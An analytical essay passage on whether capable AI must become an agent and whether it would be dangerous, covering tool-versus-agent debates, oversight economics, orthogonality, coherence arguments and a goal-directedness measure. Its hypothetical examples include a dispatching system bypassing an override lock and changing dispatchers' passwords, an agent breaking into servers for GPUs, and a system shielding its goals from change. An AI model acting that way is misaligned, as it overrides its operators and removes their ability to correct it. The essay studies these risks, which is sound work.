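|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true chance that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. Suppose a bus starts on 90% of cold mornings, and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals with 50 steps, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true 90%. With 1,000 steps, the error is at most about 1.4 points.

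The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For example, someone might ask it to bring about one of two results: the bus starts on more than eight of the next ten cold mornings, or on eight or fewer. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. Someone then repeats the request with nine in place of eight. An ideal agent that picks "more than eight" but doesn't pick "more than nine" is acting as if the chance of the bus starting each morning were between about 84% and 93%. Longer series of mornings would narrow the range.

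Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment.

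The length of the goals is essential, because a second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results without its choices revealing anything about the odds. This fits Soares's emphasis on long tasks, but he was arguing about what an agent must want, and the theorem covers only what it must know.

Richens and colleagues relate three things: a world model, a goal and a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to infer the goal. Their main theorem shows that the model can be recovered from a policy and a goal. A model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy, so the theorem does not imply that a system with a world model must act.

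The paper supports the third position in a different way. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can be used to find good policies for "any well-defined objective" without more experience of the environment, and that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning such a model. A developer who has the model has therefore already done a large part of the work of training a general agent.

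Turning a model into an agent may take little code but still require an enormous amount of computing. In chess, for example, the rules are a perfect model of what each move does to the board, yet no computer can search the whole game. But if an oracle can already produce good plans when people ask for them, it has done this search, and the plans only have to be carried out.

### Tools and agents

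People argued about this last step long before language models could plan. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and objected, among other things, that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then reports the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always stop at the report. He thought almost all software allowed this separation, and that a tool should be "our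 default picture of how AGI will work".

In the roster example, a tool would produce the table and then stop. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, illustrates his idea with an AI that has to prevent human suffering and produces two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who saw both plans would easily reject the first.

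Yudkowsky replied that the reporting step is much harder than it sounds. A route is easy to show on a map, but the full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of positions, and people can't tell from reading a DNA sequence whether it will cure cancer. The tool therefore needs a criterion for choosing what to tell them. If the criterion is that the user's expectations turn out accurate, the tool might tell a patient that death is certain, and the patient might then give up and die, making the report accurate. If the criterion is that things turn out well, the tool might do best by telling the user something false.

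He also thought Google Maps was a misleading model for a general planner. It took people decades to find a computer method for solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on human plans in every field would have to invent methods like that, doing original research and writing its own programs. It would be much more complicated than a list of options with scores.

Yudkowsky's point about reporting is strongest if developers train the tool on how people react to its reports. The disinterested predictor avoids this problem because the effects of its answers play no part in its training. Karnofsky's tool wasn't supposed to aim to influence anyone either, but he didn't specify how it would decide which of a plan's thousands of consequences to mention. In the roster example, the summary "update the roster, 90%" would be accurate, and the dispatcher might well approve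 it.

They also disagreed about what software normally does. Yudkowsky pointed out that cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move parts and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they deal with. Asking a person is worthwhile when that person's advice is good enough to justify the effort of asking, and often it isn't.

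Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that this would call for security measures to stop them, since anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to use a theory of how to make it friendly. He may be right about the remedy, but his argument doesn't reduce the pressure to build agents.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

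The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the pressure to turn tool AIs into agents will be hard to resist, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps left at their old speed limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software only doubles the overall speed. The faster the software gets, the more there is to gain from removing the person. Gwern adds that people who ask Google Maps for directions would really rather be at their destination without driving.

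Human checks may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern says, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. Similarly, a dispatcher who has approved a thousand good plans may stop reading them. The company would then be paying for a delay that no longer protects it. That would weaken both Karnofsky's case for tools and the commercial one.

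Gwern argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can take no action except to answer. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also often helps a system learn. An experimenter who chooses each test in light of the last result can learn more from the same number of tests than one who fixes them all in advance. Neural networks also gain from choosing which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on.

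This is good evidence that making choices helps with solving problems, but many of these choices affect only the system's own computation. A program that decides to spend longer on the north depot's schedule has made a choice that serves a goal, but it hasn't changed anything about the buses. Someone could allow all such choices without giving the system any way to act outside its computer. Choosing experiments to run in the real world does have effects outside the computer, and banning systems from making those choices could greatly slow some kinds of research.

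Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, makes a similar separation in a mathematical model of programs that consult AI systems. An oracle counts as agentic if it directs its own work toward a goal, has access to an environment, or both. Wang shows that an oracle that directs its own work and remembers what it has done can use fewer resources than one that starts over with each question.

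Suppose a task needs 50 exchanges, each adding 1,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words that AI companies charge for. The oracle processes about 1.3 million tokens if the user has to resend the whole record each time, but only 50,000 if the oracle keeps its own record. Wang proves that savings of this kind are possible without access to any environment, so the bus company could have them without giving the system access to the roster.

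Access also creates a risk. After a wrong answer, a user can usually ask again, but a wrong action may make the goal permanently unreachable, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file. If a task has 20 steps that each carry an independent 1% risk of this, the chance of success can't exceed about 82% (0.99^20), however many times the system retries the other steps. A company therefore has a selfish reason to keep a person involved in such steps, even if it doesn't care about safety in general.

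### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) doubted that customers who want AI want general agents. They want a translation, a spacecraft design or a proof, and he argued that a large collection of AI services could provide all of these. Services that specialise in developing AI would build a new one for each new task. The collection would be as general as any strong AI, but no part would need every ability or a goal beyond its own task.

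Drexler describes how this might work in engineering design. One component talks with people about what they want, and another turns their wishes into technical requirements. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements. People compare the results, with the help of other AI systems, before anyone builds anything. The bus company could design a timetable in the same way. Drexler sees human oversight as part of the job, because the purpose is to find out what people want and give it to them.

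He also expected competition to make the components safer, because developers would select them for doing their tasks efficiently, leaving them "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a reasonable argument that components wouldn't waste resources on unrelated goals, but it doesn't help with the roster, where going around the lock was the most efficient way to do the assigned task.

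Drexler accepted that competition would lead people to hand some decisions to machines. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, speed can matter so much that people will let AI act directly. In strategic decisions, quality matters more, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. Even a leader in a hurry could choose from a short list. He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority without becoming less competitive.

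This limits Gwern's argument considerably. Amdahl's law is a reason to remove the slowest step only if speed is valuable, and a bus company can take a week to decide whether to close a night route. But the company must reassign buses within minutes of a breakdown. The plan that got around the lock was also a small, urgent decision, so a system can do things the company has forbidden without controlling its strategy.

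Drexler thought that even with AI services available, somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He wrote that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" (CAI stands for comprehensive AI), and that services capable of developing AI would make such agents easier to build. He disagrees with the third position mostly about whether people need general agents, and much less about whether somebody will build them.

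### The cost of oversight

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues come close to stating the third position. They say high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, as in oracles and in *myopic* systems, which aim only at immediate results. But they expect the AI systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents, because of the economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight.

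Their explanation is that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use. The incentive to drop it might grow as computing gets cheaper. As a rough example, suppose an AI system does a task for $20 and a person's time to check the result costs another $20. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall fourfold each year. After three years, the AI's share would be about 31 cents, and the $20 check would make up more than 98% of the total. Dropping the check would halve a company's bill at the start, but would cut it by a factor of 65 three years later.

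This comparison leaves out the cost of mistakes. If one unchecked task in a thousand did $50,000 of damage that a person would have prevented, the check would save an average of $50 per task and would be worth keeping at $20. But companies may not pay for all the damage their systems do, and then they would drop checks that are worthwhile for everyone else. Laws, liability or cheaper checks could change that.

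Genewein and colleagues add that agents with less feedback and correction rely more on internal objectives, which increases the risk that they pursue intermediate goals in unintended ways. This is a further claim, because economic pressure can explain why a company lets software act alone, but not what the software will aim at. An agent whose objectives matched the company's could work unsupervised for months without doing anything the company objected to. Economic pressure matters because it leads companies to remove the people who would notice a mismatch.

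### How developers build and sell current systems

If the third position is right, developers who had good predictors should have turned them into agents by adding parts, and they largely have. Genewein and colleagues describe a standard process in which developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it, apply large amounts of reinforcement learning, let it compute for longer on hard questions, and connect it to search, tools and agent scaffolds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that recent models in robot and video research also blur the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions.

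But the additions have been much larger than one line of code, and some of them change the predictor itself. In the roster example, the rule that picks a plan is outside the forecaster, where a programmer can read or delete it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network itself so that it tends to produce whatever earned reward, which leaves no separate rule to delete. Karnofsky's proposal depended on separating the calculation from the action. Developers can still disconnect a model from its tools, but that doesn't undo the training or restore a pure predictor.

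Companies also sell AI that is quite unlike Karnofsky's transparent tool. Wang notes that customers of commercial agentic systems may not be able to see which models and tools the system used. They get the final response, and the bill may be the only sign of how much work the system did. They may therefore have no way to check the system's choices, even if they can check its results.

The uses that Genewein and colleagues list include a good deal of agent work. AI systems moved the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a tool for programmers, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. Even in this work, someone else still had to decide whether to use the drafts.

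The same list includes mathematical work, such as an AI system's proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, written for the proof checker Lean. The system may use many tools and run for days to find a proof, but the mathematicians who asked for it want only an answer, in the form of a text they can check. For problems like these, there is little commercial reason to let the system act in the world beyond its own computing. The bus company has more reason to do so, because it has to run its buses every day.

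Drexler's forecast has been partly right. He had stressed specialised components, but developers now adapt one broad model to translation, programming and planning. Customers do mostly buy the work by the task, however, and Genewein and colleagues expect much of it to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. An agent that a company hires for one bounded job is fairly close to what Drexler meant by a service, even if the model behind it could do almost any other job.

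## Whether the claim of danger is true by definition

Companies' reasons for building agents are facts about markets and engineering, and those facts could change. There is also a much shorter route to the conclusion that strong AI is dangerous, which seems to need only the meanings of the words:

1. A strong AI can solve any problem humans can, and perhaps more.
2. Gaining control against people's wishes is a problem.
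3. So a strong AI can solve it.
4. So strong AI is dangerous.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third, and nobody needs to examine an AI system to check this. The fourth line is different because it introduces the word "dangerous". A good locksmith can solve the problem of getting into your house while you're away, but most people would want to know whether the locksmith burgles houses before concluding that he or she is dangerous.

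### Whether humans can solve the problem of gaining control

Gaining control counts as a problem in the sense of a task with a test. The bus company's dispatching system, for example, passes the test if it runs the buses in a way the company has forbidden and nobody there can correct it or switch it off. But a task can have a clear test and no solution. Ten buses cannot cover the timetable, however intelligent the system that schedules them. The second line of the argument therefore has to mean that gaining control is a problem somebody could solve with the means available.

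That is plausible for a bus company but less obvious for the whole world. Generals have used armies to seize countries, but no person has ever seized control of humanity, so a system that could solve exactly the problems humans can solve might not be able to either. In a discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay arguing against predictions of AI doom, one participant thought that taking control would require much the same skills as running a multinational corporation, which people will want AI to do. Another replied that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best at everything relevant, including engineering, security and running large organisations, and that this is very unlikely because no human comes close. The comparison with humans weakens that reply, because a person has only one working life in which to learn and AI systems don't share that limit.

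The phrase "any problem" also creates a difficulty if it has no limits. If two rival bus companies each own a strong AI, each AI should be able to take over the other company's depots, but they can't both succeed. Whether a system can gain control depends on who is resisting and what they have to resist with, so a definition of the system alone can't settle it.

An argument of the same form leads to the opposite conclusion: keeping AI systems under human control is also a problem, so a strong AI can solve it, and so strong AI is safe. This argument is exactly as good as the original, and both go wrong by inferring what will happen from what a system can do.

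### Finding a solution, carrying it out and tending to

"Can solve" may mean that a system can find a solution, that it can carry one out, or that it tends to carry one out. Suppose a bus company insists that its dispatchers must always be able to override the software. If someone asks an oracle how a program could get around this, it might find a solution and print a workable list of steps, beginning with changing the dispatchers' passwords. A system connected to the password server could carry out the same steps, though it might run for years without doing so. A third system tends to carry them out because the dispatchers' corrections keep making the buses late.

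Some of the definitions compared earlier require only finding solutions and others also require carrying them out, but none requires a tendency like the third system's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes having capabilities from using them. It says that the commonly discussed scenarios of lost control require AI systems both to have the capabilities to undermine human control and to use them. The systems might do so because somebody designed them to, or because a technical fault produced unintended behaviour.

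For the last line of the argument to follow, four more things have to be true:

- Something makes the system take up the problem of gaining control. A user might ask for it, or control might help with some other goal.
- No stronger constraint rules the solution out. A dispatching system might care about punctuality but care more about letting people override it.
- Somebody or something carries the solution out, which takes access to passwords, machines, money or willing people.
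- Nobody stops it in time.

Some invented numbers show how much these matter. Suppose the dispatching system can certainly find a way to lock people out. On each job there is a 1% chance that it takes up the problem, a 20% chance that no constraint then rules the plan out, a 50% chance that it has the access it needs and a 10% chance that nobody stops it. The chance of a lockout is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001

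or one in 10,000. The definition of strong AI didn't supply any of these four numbers. But the gaps in the argument aren't a guarantee of safety either. If the company ran 10,000 jobs and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one lockout would be about 63%.

A defender of the argument could try to close some of the gaps by defining "solve" more strictly. If the problem is to gain control despite everything people do to prevent it, a system that can solve it can also get the access it needs and evade anyone who tries to stop it. This reading is fair, and it explains why greater ability is worrying even when nobody knows what a system wants. But it makes the second line of the argument harder to defend, because the defender must now show that such a problem has a solution. It also does not establish the other two conditions, since a system that can defeat resistance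 might still never take up the problem, or might put people's wishes first.

People could also lose control without any system taking it from them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cases in which they passively give it up. The bus company might stop employing anyone who can draw up a schedule and then find that it can't turn the software off without stopping the buses. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. The system doesn't have to solve the problem of gaining control against anybody's wishes in either case, so a reply to the four-line argument can't show that strong AI would be safe.

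It is still unclear how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that abilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests, but judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control as they grow.

### Putting the danger into the definition

One could make the argument work by changing what "strong AI" means. Steve Omohundro did something like this in his early paper on the drives of AI systems, where he wrote that by calling a system an artificial intelligence, "we mean that it has goals which it tries to accomplish". Under that definition, an oracle is not an AI at all. One could go further and reserve the term "strong AI" for systems that will take control whenever this helps them. "Strong AI is dangerous" would then be true by definition, but we would still need to find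 out whether any given system was a strong AI in that sense.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a good answer to this argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which quotes Omohundro's definition. If intelligence includes having goals by definition, he says, then people may not want to build superintelligent AI, because they could build other things that are just as useful without the same risks. Whether such alternatives exist is an engineering question that does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

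Suppose there is a 90% chance that people will build a system that can solve the full range of human problems, and a one in three chance that any such system would try to take control. If "strong AI" means the problem solver, then people will probably build strong AI, and it will probably be harmless. If "strong AI" means only the kind that tries to take control, people probably won't build it, but it will certainly try to take control if they do:

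| Meaning of "strong AI" | Chance that people build it | Chance that it tries to take control if they do | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problems humans can | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Does this and tries to take control | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The overall chance is the same under either definition. Changing the definition only moves the uncertainty from one column to the other. It is a mistake to use both definitions at once by combining the 90% from the first row with the 100% from the second.

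In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggested why people might reason this way. When they don't understand how a system gets its results, the easiest way to predict its behavior is to assume it has a goal and ask what would achieve that goal. If they then imagine the system becoming far more capable, they predict that it will gather power. But this prediction comes partly from their ignorance of how the system works, which ought to make them less sure of it. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse the argument in this bare form, but he suggested that it might be influencing people anyway.

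### Two kinds of intelligence

Philosophers have mostly discussed a longer argument, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival.

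Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on *general intelligence*, the full range of human thinking and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning in this way, the argument is invalid, because its premises are about different things.

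Müller and Cannon then check whether either meaning works throughout. They doubt that a system with only instrumental intelligence would get out of control. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go but can't consider anything outside the game. To threaten anyone, it would have to take outside facts into account, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think that calling both "just 'problem solving'" misses this difference.

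Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for systems with general intelligence. If a system can think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent to win at Go, they see no reason why it couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning. People can reconsider their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, might decide that it was a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent system, able to have every other useful thought about its goal, would be unable to think that the goal is a bad one.

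In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He explains that a superintelligent system could consider whether to change its goal, but would need a standard for deciding. If its goal is to make paperclips and it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever leads to more paperclips. Usually it will therefore keep its goal. An exception is if a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system adopts a new goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The system would then change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

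Häggström also points out that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go player could consider whether killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing all humans is bad is false, and a more intelligent system is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

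This reply depends on the system judging good and bad by its own goal. Häggström admits that the reply could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and a system that discovers them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He adds that humanity might not be safe even if all three claims are true. If the objective truth is that pleasure is all that matters, a superintelligence might turn everyone into whatever material feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

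In another answer, Häggström uses a definition in place of an argument. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that a system that did this had never had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. But if a final goal is by definition one that such reflection can't change, then systems trivially keep their final goals, and nobody has shown that real systems will have such goals. Häggström concedes that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

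In an online debate about the paper with Müller and Cannon, one reader objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns what a system pursues, not what it believes, so a system could know that its goal was wrong and still pursue it. Another reader asked people to imagine that everyone they love is in a secret prison and will go free only if white wins a particular game of Go, and that the other people they can see are unconscious simulations. The reader argued that anyone in this position would bribe the opponent, take care not to be switched off and give no thought to honourable play, and that none of this would show a lack of intelligence. The reader added that even if reflection did improve goals, a system might be too busy to reflect until millions of years after it had destroyed all life.

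I think these replies mostly succeed. 

Recognizing that one can't win after being switched off requires a broad view of the means to winning. A system could be excellent at this and have no inclination to ask whether the end, winning, is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon's own general, for example, chooses which battles to fight, but her skill at this doesn't depend on asking whether her country deserves to win.

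Their distinction between the soldier and the general still helps in assessing the four-line argument. A system that can solve any problem people give it may not look for problems nobody gave it, and gaining control would usually be one of those. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that the system would look for them, because it implies only that a bad goal is possible.

Häggström's conclusion is also modest. He counts any probability above zero as a risk, so he needs only some chance that the Tall Order is false. Hardly anything about the future has a probability of exactly zero, so this conclusion is almost as easy to reach as one that follows from a definition. Häggström stresses that he doesn't mean a tiny risk, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, but he bases that figure on a book's worth of other considerations. Müller and Cannon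 accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

### When "goal-directed" excludes nothing

Danger can also seem to follow from the mathematics of rational choice. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that a system will waste things it values unless it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a dispatcher will pay $1 to swap a parking space at the north depot for one at the central depot, $1 to swap central for south, and $1 to swap south for north. After three swaps she has the space she started with and $3 less. A very intelligent system would presumably avoid such losses. Some people infer that it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue a goal, and that this would be disastrous if the goal were even slightly wrong.

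Shah's post attacks the middle of this inference. Whatever a system does, one can write down a utility function that it maximises:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. For example, a broken bus stop sign might flash 12, 7, 7 and 31. If it gets one point each time it shows the number it actually shows at that moment, and would get nothing for any other number, it scores four out of four. No other sequence could do as well, so the sign is a perfect maximiser. Shah's own example is a robot that constantly twitches.

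If "goal-directed" means only "maximises some utility function", every system is goal-directed, and the word doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Shah concludes that knowing a system is intelligent, without further facts about the world, "does not let you infer that it has goals". He imagines a system that predicts the future accurately and knows how to change it, but whose predictions have no effect on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

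Soares's "almost tautological" link between success and wanting escapes this objection because he requires a system to reach the same outcome despite obstacles, which the sign doesn't do. In an earlier post, Shah similarly says that a goal should help people predict what a system will do in a new situation. He compares two perfect tic-tac-toe players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player adapts, as though it was trying to win, while the second starts losing to almost anyone.

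Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thought Shah had answered the wrong question, because coherence might make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. She also argued that a system can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict. Her example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted this series of deals. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, and a competitor without this flaw would have an advantage.

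Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a system that stops working against itself pushes harder in some direction. She doesn't claim that advanced AI will therefore have goals in the worrying sense, since nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices. The pressure may also not apply directly to a system that has no preferences.

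Others defend the original argument by pointing out that developers usually train AI systems by rewarding results, which would weed out a system that valued going around in circles for its own sake. This is a good reason to expect systems to care about outcomes, and it is consistent with what Shah wrote, because it relies on a fact about training that the theorems don't contain. But it leaves open which outcomes a system would care about, and how much. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that training or the market may favour a kind of goal-directedness that doesn't lead a system to try to control everything. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

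### Weak, middle and strong claims

People who agree that "strong AI would be dangerous" may be agreeing to very different claims. The weak claim is that a strong AI could find a way to gain control if one exists. A stronger and more useful claim is that some of the systems people are likely to build would have a serious chance of gaining control against people's wishes. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* makes a similar claim, that advanced systems tend to have disastrous goals and are competent enough to achieve them. AI Impacts judges that argument "suggestive but not watertight".

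The strongest claim is that almost any strong AI would take control if people built it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a claim of this sort in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that they support it with theory and parables instead of evidence. Some reliance on theory is unavoidable, because nobody can observe a system that doesn't exist yet. But a claim about nearly every possible design needs much more support than a plausible story about how one design could go wrong.

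| Reading | What it claims | Is it true by definition? | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A strong AI could find a way to gain control against people's wishes, if one exists | Yes, if the definition covers problems this hard | Whether a way exists, and whether anyone will build such a system |
| Middle | Some strong AI that people are likely to build would have a serious chance of gaining control | No | What these systems tend to do, what access they have, which constraints hold and whether people could stop them |
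| Strong | Almost any strong AI would gain control if people built it | Only if the definition includes trying to gain control and succeeding | That nearly every design would try, and that safeguards would nearly always fail; with the loaded definition, whether anyone will build such a system |

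## Whose goal it is and how goal-directedness is measured

Whether a strong AI would try to gain control depends partly on whose goals it pursues. The term "goal-directed" obscures this because it has two meanings, which Matt MacDermott separated in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen. A goal-directed system may have a lasting goal that it works toward capably in every context, or it may be able to work capably toward many assigned goals, with the context determining which one it pursues, if any.

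MacDermott thought that a highly capable system must be good at pursuing assigned goals but need not have a lasting goal, which he considered far more obviously dangerous. Gillen thought that assigned goals are unstable, so a capable enough system would end up with a lasting one.

They agreed that hard tasks need some goal-directedness. An AI that carries out a six-month research project has to choose an objective, divide it into smaller ones, test ideas and change its plans when they fail. But suppose the AI would benefit from more GPUs, the chips AI systems run on, and knows how to break into a server that has some. MacDermott thought it might finish the project with the chips it had and see no reason to break in.

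### How far the planning spreads

Gillen first took this to mean a system with a goal and strict rules against certain methods. He accepted that such a system could exist and be stable, but thought giving it the rules would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

MacDermott suggested that a system learning from human work picks up tactics and ways to combine them. If seizing chips isn't among those tactics, the system may never consider it. The same system might choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has seen. A system could therefore know a lot but use that knowledge for planning in only some areas.

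Gillen doubted that they would stay separate in a system capable of original research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research constantly runs into things the researcher doesn't know or have.
2. A system that trains on thousands of varied research problems will learn a general habit of noticing what is missing, finding it and using it.
3. A shortage of chips is one more thing that is missing.
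4. So the system will look for chips too, by searching for passwords or messaging people who have access.

He claimed that any novel six-month project would have more than ten parts that differed more from the training data than this search for chips does. MacDermott said he could not refute this, though neither knew how to measure such differences.

The argument gives reason to think the system would probably look for more chips, but not that it would steal them. A system that trains on ordinary work also meets thousands of limits on what it may use, and a habit of respecting those limits could carry over to new situations just as well. Even if the system did steal the chips, it would do so to finish the project somebody gave it. The theft would be an unintended step toward an assigned goal, and such a step can be dangerous even if the system has no lasting goal.

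MacDermott then argued that things other than goals can shape what a capable system does. Suppose developers train a model to print only "blah" whenever its prompt contains "blah". He expected it to learn a simple switch rather than search for the best way to print "blah". Or suppose they train it never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning. It might become less likely to try techniques with names like "graph aggregation", even though it has no goal of avoiding them.

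Gillen accepted the "blah" case for a single word and agreed that training can instil habits that aren't goals, but he expected strong problem-solving to override them. For example, a researcher with a peculiar style might notice after six months that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and then practise having them.

### Whether assigned goals could merge

A system that can notice and correct its own habits might also examine its goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a 2025 forum post, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant comparing reviews of a product. After sorting out the fake reviews, it checks why it was doing that and recalls that the user wanted to know how good the product was. Such checks are useful in long tasks, but the assistant could also use them to examine why it does what users want.

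The system might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, which would change little. It might instead conclude that its habits in different contexts amount to many goals, and that it should combine them into one. According to the post, it might then hold on to the combined goal. A system with the goals of making paperclips and collecting stamps can't put all its effort into both, so it has to rank them. Once it has done so, it has reason to stop its future self from changing the ranking.

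Training on long tasks may not prevent this. According to the post, such training teaches a system to stick to a goal throughout a task, but the goal can be almost anything, so the training gives it no particular reason to keep treating users' requests as final.

The ranking argument assumes that the system already has several goals that outlast its tasks. If the bus company's dispatching system has no goal once the company closes a job, it has nothing to protect from the next day's job. The argument therefore better explains how weak lasting goals could become strong than how purely assigned goals could become lasting. It also depends on memory, because conclusions that a system doesn't retain overnight can't constrain it the next day. The post's author had found no experiments that directly tested the effects of such reasoning.

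A commenter on the dialogue suggested blocking reflection above a certain level to stop the process. The dispatching system could rethink its whole approach to the roster but not examine why it works for the company. The commenter compared this to people who do their jobs for decades without thinking about what the work serves. Gillen agreed that this was possible but didn't expect ordinary training to produce a reliable block. The block would have to hold even after six months on an impossible problem, when questioning everything might be the only way forward.

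### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

Nobody can settle these disagreements without some way of telling how goal-directed a system is, and toward what. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to credit a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is a number for how much it helps. For a single choice it is

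MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(d) − log(1/n)]

- d is the option the system chooses, and n is the number of options.
- p_β(d) is the probability that a seeker of the goal would choose d. The seeker is as random as it can be for a given level of success, which β sets. At β = 0 it chooses completely at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably.
- E is the average over what the system actually does.

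For a series of choices, one adds up the terms. The subtraction compares the goal-based prediction with a blind guess.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then a cheese-seeker that also succeeds 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

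A blind guess gets log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be equally predictable from the cheese's location.

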